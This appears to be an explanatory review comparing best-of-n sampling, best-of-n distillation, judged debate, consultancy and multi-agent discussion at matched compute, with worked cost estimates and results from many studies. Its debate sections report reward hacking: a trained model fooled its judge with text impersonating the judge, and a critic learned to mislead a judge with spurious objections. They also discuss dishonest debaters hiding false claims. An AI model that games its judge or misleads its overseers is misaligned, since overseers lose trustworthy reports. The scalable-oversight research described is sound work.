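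Alignment work usually aims for answers that people would judge helpful, honest or safe, which no program can check reliably. A developer would instead pick answers with a reward model, often the same one used for RL, so the perfect-picker figures are upper limits on what best-of-n could do.

Bhatnagar's results don't clearly show how well that would work. For images containing text, using the reward as the picker gave an exchange rate of 5.6. For images of familiar objects, best-of-16 with the GenEval reward as the picker reached 43%, compared with 55% for one image from the model trained on that reward. This may be because RL averages the reward's mistakes over many prompts, whereas a picker's mistake on one prompt directly determines what the user gets. Gao and colleagues did use learned reward models for text, but their results don't give an exchange rate.

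The difference between prompt types probably carries over, because it follows from how sampling works. If a model answers a request safely half the time, four samples have a 94% chance of including a safe answer. If only one answer in 500 is safe, even 500 samples have just a 63% chance. A test set made up mostly of requests the model often answers safely would show a low exchange rate and hide the requests where best-of-n is useless, so developers should measure the rate separately for each kind of request, especially the rare and dangerous ones.

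The choice of judge is likely to bias this comparison too. Researchers often use one language model to judge another's answers. If the judge resembles the model that picks the best of the n samples, it may miss the same mistakes and make best-of-n look better than it is. If it resembles the reward used for training, it may overrate RL instead. When both methods use the same reward model, a judge similar to it could overrate both, and either method could rank higher.

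### Training best-of-n into the model

A developer can also train a model to give in one attempt the answer that best-of-n would have chosen. This is called best-of-n distillation, and it moves the extra sampling from use to training. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, developed at Google DeepMind.

BOND (best-of-n distillation) trains the model to match best-of-n, which multiplies the original probability of a long answer by n × u^(n−1), where u is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. It estimates u by sampling other answers to the same prompt and counting how many the answer beats or ties with. The target is also the ideal solution of a KL-penalised RL problem in which the reward is ln u and the penalty's weight, β, is 1/(n − 1). A larger n therefore means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model.

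This reward depends only on an answer's rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same. The logarithm also gives the model a strong incentive to avoid bad answers. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these features may make the method harder to exploit than ordinary RL.

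Two divergences measure how far the model is from the target. Forward KL averages over the answers that best-of-n would choose, and reducing it amounts to training the model to imitate those answers. This pushes the model to cover all the good answers but may also lead it to give some poor ones. Backward KL averages over the model's own answers, and reducing it is a form of RL. This concentrates the model on high-ranking answers but risks reducing variety. BOND uses a weighted mixture of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence. In a test on summarising news articles with n = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the rank of the model's answers about as much as backward KL alone.

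Each training step would take a lot of compute if n were large, so BOND can work in rounds. Choosing the better of two best-of-2 answers is the same as best-of-4, so a model that has learned best-of-2 can supply the samples for the next round. If every round worked perfectly, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024 without comparing more than two candidates at a time. The reward model's mistakes would also accumulate, so the developer still has to decide when to stop.

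The earlier worked example, in which a plain answer took 1 unit of compute and an RL practice answer took 6, allows a rough estimate of BOND's training compute. In the summarisation test, BOND drew 16 extra answers per prompt to estimate ranks. Writing and scoring them adds 32 units to the 6 for the practice answer, and an update on the best one adds 3, for a total of 41 units per prompt, or 41 million for a million training prompts. Best-of-8 takes 16 units per question and the distilled model takes 1, so distillation would break even after about 2.7 million questions, compared with 400,000 for RL. Drawing fewer extra answers would lower this figure but make the estimated ranks noisier.

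Variational best-of-n trains the model toward the same target using only backward KL. It raises the average of (n − 1) × ln u while keeping the model close to the original. The model doesn't have to imitate best-of-n winners, but training still requires an estimate of each answer's rank, u.

WIND, short for win rate dominance, approximates many rounds of best-of-n distillation with fewer samples. It treats the rounds as a game in which a model competes against itself to produce the answers that the judge prefers, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and trains the model towards the solution of this game.

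Distillation reduces the compute needed to use best-of-n, but it doesn't correct the picker's mistakes. If a model learned to imitate best-of-16 with the practical picker perfectly in Bhatnagar's experiment, it would score 58.8% with a single image. The original model scores 41.2% with the same compute per image, and the RL-trained model scores 9 points higher than the distilled model would.

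## Debate and consultancy at matched cost

In the earlier worked example, a judged debate took 11 units of compute per question and consultancy took 4. A judge's better verdicts after a debate could come from the opponent, the extra compute, or several other differences between the two set-ups.

### What changes besides the opponent

A debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one, so the judge of a debate reads about twice as much text. When there are only two possible answers, the judge of a debate also reads a case for the right one every time. In the original form of consultancy, researchers assign the consultant an answer at random, so half the time the judge reads only a case for the wrong answer. A judge who trusted such a consultant completely would be right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knew.

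Random assignment also makes the consultant defend answers it would otherwise reject. Most debates with assigned sides put one speaker in the same position, but the judge hears the other side too. A chatbot normally gives the answer it rates best, so assigned consultancy is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

Other forms of consultancy remove some of these differences. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In ensembled consultancy, two consultants argue for different answers in separate sessions, and researchers average the judge's scores. In double consultancy, the judge sees both consultants' speeches together. Neither consultant sees the other's speeches, so debate differs from double consultancy only in letting the speakers reply to each other.

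The table gives the compute for each form, using the lengths from the worked example (a 200-token question and three 150-token speeches per speaker).

| Set-up | Speakers | Is the right answer always defended? | Must a speaker defend an answer it rejects? | Compute (plain answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 1 | Half the time | Often | 4 |
| Open consultancy | 1 | Only when the consultant is right | No | 4 |
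| Ensembled consultancy | 2 | Yes, in separate sessions | Usually one of them | 9 |
| Double consultancy | 2 | Yes | Usually one of them | 8 |
| Debate with assigned sides | 2 | Yes | Usually one of them | 11 |

Double consultancy takes about three quarters as much compute as debate because the consultants don't read each other's speeches. Giving each consultant a fourth speech would raise its total to 12 units, slightly more than debate's.

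### The experiments of 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with assigned consultancy on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate led to more accurate verdicts, and its advantage grew as the speakers became more persuasive.

Part of that advantage came from a gullible judge, which agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge agreeing that often can be right on at most 60% of questions.

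*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. Where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than answering alone, but giving the judge the article helped more. On text questions with no hidden article, debate gave the two mid-strength judges little or no benefit over answering alone.

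The debates in this experiment used a lot of compute. Both debaters wrote four drafts of each of their three speeches and kept the one that the model rated most persuasive, so each debate took 24 drafts. Accuracy didn't fall substantially when debaters wrote one draft instead of four, or when the debate had one round instead of three. A debate with only two drafts, one per debater, might therefore have been about as accurate, although Kenton and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

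They also compared open consultancy and open debate, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. It chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, judges usually accepted the consultant's choice, right or wrong. In open debate, where a second debater had to oppose the first one's choice, judges caught many more wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate's consistent lead in overall accuracy therefore depended on consultants having to defend wrong answers half the time.

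Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, introduced ensembled and double consultancy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to persuade a judge, once as a debater and once as a consultant, again using stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts to make it less gullible. On 433 test questions, its accuracy was:

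| Set-up | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy, assigned | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Double consultancy was the strongest baseline. Of debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy, 4 points came from hearing a case for each answer and 3 more from seeing the two cases together. That leaves 2 points for everything specific to debate, including the debaters' different training.

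This comparison is closer to equal compute than the worked example suggests. The stories are more than 10,000 tokens long, and a speaker must process the story to write each speech, so reading an opponent's speeches adds little compute. Debate and double consultancy each had four speeches and needed about the same compute, while single consultancy had two and needed about half as much. At equal compute, debate's lead was therefore about 2 points rather than 9.

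Replying to the opponent seems to have contributed little to accuracy. Verdicts were as accurate after debates with one speech per side, in which neither side could reply, as after debates with two speeches per side.

Debate looked better when Arnesen and colleagues followed the models through training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters learned to win, but didn't change as the consultants learned to persuade. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Comparing the two methods at equal compute at only one point in training can therefore miss a difference that grows as training continues.

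### A critic or a second consultant

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on tasks where the judge could see everything. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer. In consultancy, it then gave two speeches defending the answer. In debate, a critic first stated whether it agreed, and then both models gave two speeches. A weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct.

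They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100. This matters because consultancy tends to make judges approve more answers.

The table shows debate's lead over consultancy for five pairs of models, in points of macro-F1 with 95% intervals. The last column shows how much the critic's opening statement helped a judge who otherwise saw only the answer.

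| Debater / judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy | Gain from the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 2.3 |

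Debate helped a lot in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers, with little change in how many right answers they rejected.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases after consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

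The critic's opening accounted for nearly all the gain. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the opening agreed on the verdict 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate.

For the compute comparison, this finding matters more than debate's overall lead. Suppose the question and answer have the lengths in the worked example, every speech and the critic's opening are 150 tokens long, and all the models are the same size. Writing an answer and having the judge read it takes 2 units. Adding the critic's opening brings this to 3.6, consultancy with two speeches takes 5.5, and the full debate takes 12.4.

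By this estimate, one critique uses less compute than consultancy. It also led to much better verdicts in the first Qwen pairing, with a macro-F1 of 84.6 against 69.2 for consultancy. But the estimate leaves out private reasoning, and checking a program may take more reasoning than defending one. If the critic reasoned for about 950 tokens more than the consultant, the two methods would use equal compute.

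Elasky and colleagues also tested whether extra compute explained debate's lead. They added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the first one's work. In the first Qwen pairing, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance. In the second, with the 4-billion-parameter judge, it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points, a statistically significant loss. More one-sided argument therefore did not substitute for a critic in the first pairing, where debate had led by 14 points. The second pairing could not test the explanation because debate had no lead there.

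Elasky and colleagues call this test preliminary. It covered only the programming problems, and it matched the number of speakers rather than the number of tokens. Each consultant defended whatever answer it had written, so both could be defending the same mistake. In the double consultancy that Arnesen and colleagues tested, the consultants instead defended opposing answers and the judge chose between them. The test also didn't compare a critic with a consultant that had to argue that the proposer's answer was wrong.

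Others have questioned whether this format counts as debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer. In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post on the project, a reader called the format a grader with extra scaffolding, and the person who replied conceded that it isn't adversarial. The experiment is good evidence for giving a judge an independent review, but weaker evidence about two models that are each trying to win.

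### Other ways to spend the compute

Elasky and colleagues reran the judging step of the first Qwen pairing with a simpler prompt and with a larger judge, keeping the same answers and speeches. The simpler prompt didn't tell the judge to distrust the proposer's defence or to work through an example itself, as the main prompt did. The larger judge was Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the proposer and critic. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

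| What the judge saw | Smaller judge, main prompt | Smaller judge, simpler prompt | Larger judge, main prompt | Larger judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 14.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

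The simpler prompt cut debate's 14-point lead almost in half without additional model calls. The larger judge alone cut it to 3.3 points, and both changes together cut it to 1.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Debate scored about the same throughout, so the lead shrank because consultancy improved. Much of the original lead therefore came from the judge's poor performance without a critic, which was partly due to the prompt.

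With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the simpler prompt lowered scores in all four formats, by 2 to 7 points, partly because the judge more often gave verdicts in a form the software couldn't read.

The larger judge scored 80.1 reading only the answer, while the smaller judge scored 83.3 after a full debate and 84.6 after only the critic's opening. The 95% intervals overlap. At the lengths assumed above, a full debate with the smaller judge puts about five times as many tokens through the large model as the larger judge does alone. The critic's opening takes only about 15% more large-model tokens than the larger judge alone, plus one reading by the smaller judge, so it is clearly a better use of compute than the full debate.

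A developer may have a reason not to use the larger judge, since debate is meant for cases where people trust the weaker judge and not the stronger model. Letting the stronger model judge its own answers would defeat that purpose. But the experiment doesn't show that the smaller judge provides much protection. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts. They may mostly have adopted the critic's opinion, which would be dangerous if the critic were trying to mislead them.

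Another option is to sample the smaller judge several times and take its most common verdict, but only a critic could point out something the judge misses on every reading.

### Debate during training

All the comparisons with Elasky's critic used models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL on mathematics problems, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. In the baseline, a model wrote a solution and a weaker judge decided whether it was right, much as in open consultancy. In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

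At their best checkpoints, the baseline solved 72.6% of held-out problems and the debate-trained model solved 74.7%. Training on the correct answers, which requires no judge, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the correct answers.

Debate and the baseline didn't use equal compute. Debate training needed more steps to reach its best accuracy, because only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions and the learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's. But more steps wouldn't have helped the baseline. Its accuracy fell as training continued, because the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding text that impersonated the judge. The debate-trained model stayed accurate for much longer. This makes debate's lead more convincing than most leads measured at unequal compute, at least against this baseline.

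The training experiment also suggests that rebuttals may help a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, adding a rebuttal to the critique improved results and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critique alone, so extra compute for the debaters partly replaced reasoning by the judge. With the normal judge, rebuttals gave no advantage, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found for finished models.

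More text from the critic can do harm. Without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer statements and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle mistakes. In a similar experiment with a different model, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* used best-of-n as a stand-in for training. According to Kenton and colleagues, it found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that further optimising the critic added little.

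### When people judge

When the judge is human, reading time may matter more than compute. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, averaging about 11 minutes each, and could ask questions in both formats.

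Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell by about 7 points after consultancy. Among sceptics, debate's lead in final accuracy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The consultant was assigned a random side to defend. Combining the published results gives 84% accuracy when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held for an open consultant, which chooses its own side, it would need to be right about 70% of the time to match debate's 70.1%. It would probably need to be right more often than that, because models tend to choose wrongly on harder questions, where people are also less likely to notice the mistake. Still, debate's 10-point lead over assigned consultancy doesn't show that it would beat an open consultant that is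 usually right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to open consultancy. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, which resembles double consultancy.

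People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to show that the arguments helped. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer. But on questions where the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others. As with open debate in the 2024 experiments, hearing both sides helped most where oversight is most needed, so a test with few such cases may show no overall benefit.

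In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After assigned consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance.

The two groups' accuracy differed by 10 points at the start, so the changes in accuracy are better evidence than the final scores. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24 points. Debate's gain was statistically significant, but its final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

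Using more people per question seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups after a debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the group discuss the question did not improve accuracy. A vote takes several people's reading time, so a fair test would compare it with one person reading for longer or checking other sources.

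Results with AI judges were less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. Experiments with AI judges use much less human time, but they may not predict whether debate will help human judges.

### What theorists assume about the debaters

Theorists have mostly tried to reduce the judge's effort while allowing the debaters a great deal of it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the early assumption that an AI could solve any problem in PSPACE while a human could solve only those in P. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time, so its hardest problems may take exponentially many steps.

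Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge needs to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. One debater writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step it is, then checks that step's result against its two inputs. For a computation with s simple logical steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Going from a million steps to a billion raises this from about 23 bits to about 33, but the first debater has to write a thousand times as much. Comparing these two debates by the judge's effort would therefore hide most of the difference in their total compute.

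Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, limits the honest debater's work as well. An honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 10,000 steps against about 10³⁰. If the guarantee applied to real models, the honest side could win with less compute than its opponent.

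The guarantee doesn't cover every kind of argument. A dishonest debater may be able to break a false claim into smaller claims so that even an expert can't tell which of them is false. For example, a mathematical test can show that a large number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater could say that the number is prime and claim, for each of a thousand ranges, that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater might have to factor the number to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

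Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, addresses this problem by changing the second debater's job. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The estimator only needs probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong with the compute it has, so it doesn't have to find the false part. An honest debater can then win with about as much compute as its opponent, provided that very small changes in the probabilities don't change the main conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this as progress on the obfuscated-arguments problem.

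These guarantees apply to debaters that have learned to play their roles nearly as well as possible, and prompted models may not have. Most of the experiments also gave both debaters the same model and similar limits, so they provide little evidence about the effect of giving one side more compute. The 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a partial exception because it matched debaters of different strengths against each other. All five debaters did better when defending the right answer. Choosing the best of four drafts appeared to make Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but didn't make the judge significantly more accurate.

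## Discussion among models and voting over independent answers

Unlike judged debate, multi-agent discussion has no judge to persuade, so the obvious alternative is to ask the same models more times and count the votes. Voting makes sense if the models are trying to answer correctly, but judged debate is meant for cases where people can't assume that. If a model gives a misleading answer on purpose, many copies of it will probably vote for the same answer.

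Evidence about discussion among models therefore doesn't settle questions about judged debate, or vice versa. Even if voting beat discussion on every test, an opponent might still help a judge. Debate's lead over consultancy also doesn't show that models answer better after talking to each other. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that judged debate has done best when one side has information the other lacks. In a discussion, by contrast, the agents usually all read the same question.

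### Two ways to use nine calls

In *Reasoning in Token Economies* (June 2024), Wang, Jain and colleagues argued early on for comparing such methods at equal budgets. They found that majority voting often beats more elaborate ways of prompting a model when both have the same budget. Several studies in 2026 made this kind of equal-budget comparison for discussion among models.

Ferreira and colleagues tested discussion on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered each question, revised their answers twice, each time after reading the other two answers, and then voted. This takes nine calls, so they compared it with a vote among nine independent answers. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models, with 100 questions per task.

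| Task | One agent | Discussion | Nine independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Most models had already mastered the arithmetic task. On the other three tasks, discussion scored 3 to 7 points higher than one agent, but voting over nine independent answers did just as well. Voting led discussion by 2.3 points on everyday knowledge, and the other differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from zero.

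Both methods generated about the same amount of text. But the discussing agents also read each other's answers, so discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. A comparison at equal total tokens would have matched discussion against a vote among about 30 answers.

Limits on text length nearly led to two wrong conclusions in this experiment. In one comparison, discussion initially trailed voting by 1.8 points. Five models that reason at length had filled their context windows (the maximum text a model can handle at once) with earlier messages and returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. With larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.1 points.

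On graduate-level science questions, the error instead favoured discussion, which seemed to lead by 3.2 points. Eight models were limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens when they should have had 40,960. This hurt the independent answers more, because agents in later rounds of discussion could build on the others' answers and finish early. With the full limit, discussion trailed by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Discussion wrote only about 60% as many tokens as the nine votes on these questions, so a comparison that counted only written tokens would favour it slightly.

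### The cost of reading

A formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the number of independent answers that use as many tokens as a discussion among K agents over T rounds:

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

The first part counts the calls, and the second accounts for each agent reading the latest answers of the K − 1 others in every round after the first. The number r is the answer's share of the tokens in a plain call, which is 0.6 for a 200-token question and a 300-token answer.

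With those lengths, three agents over three rounds use as many tokens as 16 independent answers, and five agents use the same number as 39 independent answers. The figure for three agents rises to about 20 if each agent also rereads its own answer, as in the earlier example. If every agent receives the whole transcript instead of just the latest answers, the figures rise to 25 for three agents and 60 for five, because the transcript gets longer each round.

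Reading other agents' messages can also leave less room for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) studies agents that have to fit both in one context window. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each message takes 300. An agent working alone has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning. An agent in a group of five has to read four messages, which leaves 600. If a solution takes 800 tokens, the agent working alone can finish it, but no agent in the group can.

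Nguyen and colleagues compared discussion with voting at 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat discussion at 93% of them, though many of the differences were small. In a statistical test, voting was significantly better in 57% of cases and discussion in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. Voting probably also used less compute, because only the discussions included a round of revision.

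Most of voting's advantage came from tight context windows. The advantage averaged 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens, where some groups had almost no room left to answer, and less than one point with 6,000. One model's tests on school arithmetic showed no detectable difference up to 32,000 tokens. The 93% is therefore good evidence about agents that are short of space, but not a general estimate of how often voting wins. Long reasoning can make even a large window tight, though. In the science test by Ferreira and colleagues, three agents that could each reason for 40,000 tokens produced prompts of more than 100,000 tokens by the third round.

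### What happens to the votes

Discussion also makes the votes less independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent has a 60% chance of being right. A vote among three independent agents is right 65% of the time, and a vote among nine is right 73% of the time. If the three agents instead talk for two more rounds and whoever is outnumbered joins the majority, the vote is still right 65% of the time, although the group has made nine calls. To match nine independent votes, the discussion would have to correct enough wrong majorities to raise accuracy by another 8 points.

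Real discussions correct some wrong majorities. Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion among three copies of one model overturned 43% of wrong first-round majorities. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about two to one. This net gain seems roughly enough to make up for the lost votes, which would explain why the two methods so often tie.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes the changes with a simple model. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability a in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, the agents' accuracy moves towards a/(a + b), which is 75% when a = 30% and b = 10%. In that case, accuracy rises with every round if it starts below 75% and falls if it starts above. The model is crude because it assumes that an agent is equally easy to sway whether one of the others disagrees or all of them do.

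Most of the benefit of discussion comes in the early rounds. Ferreira and colleagues found that average accuracy across ten teams of different models rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% with three to five.

Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence that the answer is right. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model discussed 250 difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds. They agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Discussion can remove disagreement without correcting the mistake, which makes disagreement less useful as a warning that a person should check the answer.

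### Coordination, extra samples and extra thinking

PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) is a method for working out why a group of agents does better than a single answer. The gain may come from coordination (reading one another's answers), more samples, or more tokens to think with.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025. Across 14 pairings of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote on the answers five agents wrote before reading each other's was right 74.7% of the time, and a discussion among the five was right 71.5% of the time. The extra samples added almost 8 points and the discussion lost about 3 of them, leaving a net gain of 4.5.

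A vote like this is a convenient baseline because the first round of the discussion already produces the answers it needs. The two compute budgets don't have to be exactly equal. If a baseline uses no more compute than the discussion and does at least as well, that rules out a gain from coordination. To show a gain, the discussion has to beat a baseline that used at least as much compute.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 configurations of multi-agent systems from nine published studies. The system was no better than a suitable baseline in 356 of them and better in 51. The other 109 couldn't be decided from the published figures. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a group had beaten a single answer, the group no longer led when the baseline could draw several samples. But six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so these numbers don't show how common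 real gains are.

In the new experiment with Llama, discussion was right on 56.7% of questions with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote among 16 answers was right on 58.1% with about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in voting's favour to 3.5 in discussion's, so a small benefit from discussion remains possible. Discussion was still right on 55.0% of questions when each message from another agent was replaced by an answer to an unrelated question, so the content of the messages apparently made little difference.

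An alternative to voting is to let one agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave one agent the same cap on thinking tokens as each of five multi-agent designs, on questions that required combining several facts. The table shows accuracy for the single agent and two of the designs, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the discussion design, two agents answered and criticised each other before another model call chose the final answer. In the other design, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer.

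| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Discussion | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At every cap above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. Discussion may have done better there because the cap didn't cover the answers and criticisms that its agents wrote for each other.

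The last column shows that independent samples aren't always the best alternative either. At 1,000 tokens, splitting the budget among several agents left each with too few tokens to think, and they did 8 points worse than one agent thinking for longer. To find out whether discussion is worthwhile, a developer should therefore compare it with both voting and longer thinking.

The single agent also achieved its results with fewer thinking tokens than the groups used under the same caps. However, discussion with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 to 5 points higher than the standard single agent on one set of questions at the two largest caps. Asking the single agent to analyse the question more carefully before answering narrowed that gap.

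### When discussion might be worth the compute

The best evidence for discussion at equal compute comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested many settings of each method on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and up to about 20 times the compute of one answer. The best voting setting scored 68.7% and the best discussion setting 70.0%. A mixture-of-agents system, in which copies of the model rewrite one another's answers in layers and a final copy merges them, scored 71.4%. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, so more samples probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

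A lead of 1.3 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, and the best result from many settings is usually partly luck. The 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is harder to attribute to chance. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the same kind of system with the smaller Llama model and found it 7.2 points worse than voting at equal tokens (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8).

The larger model may be better at merging answers. How compute is measured may matter too, because Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated running time. Chips can process many input tokens at once but generate output tokens one at a time, so rereading adds less to running time than to a token count. In their results, discussion worked best with more agents than rounds, and two rounds were enough.

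Researchers often suggest mixing different models, which are less likely to make the same mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion among different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% among copies of one model. Even so, across 80 teams of three different models, discussion scored 1.0 point lower than nine votes drawn from the same three models (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6).

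Mixing models helped, with or without discussion. In 19 cases, a team with weaker members beat its best member by at least 10 points after discussion. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points, while voting without discussion gained 16.4. Discussion had a small but significant lead of 0.4 points in teams of only strong models, so the result might differ for models stronger than these.

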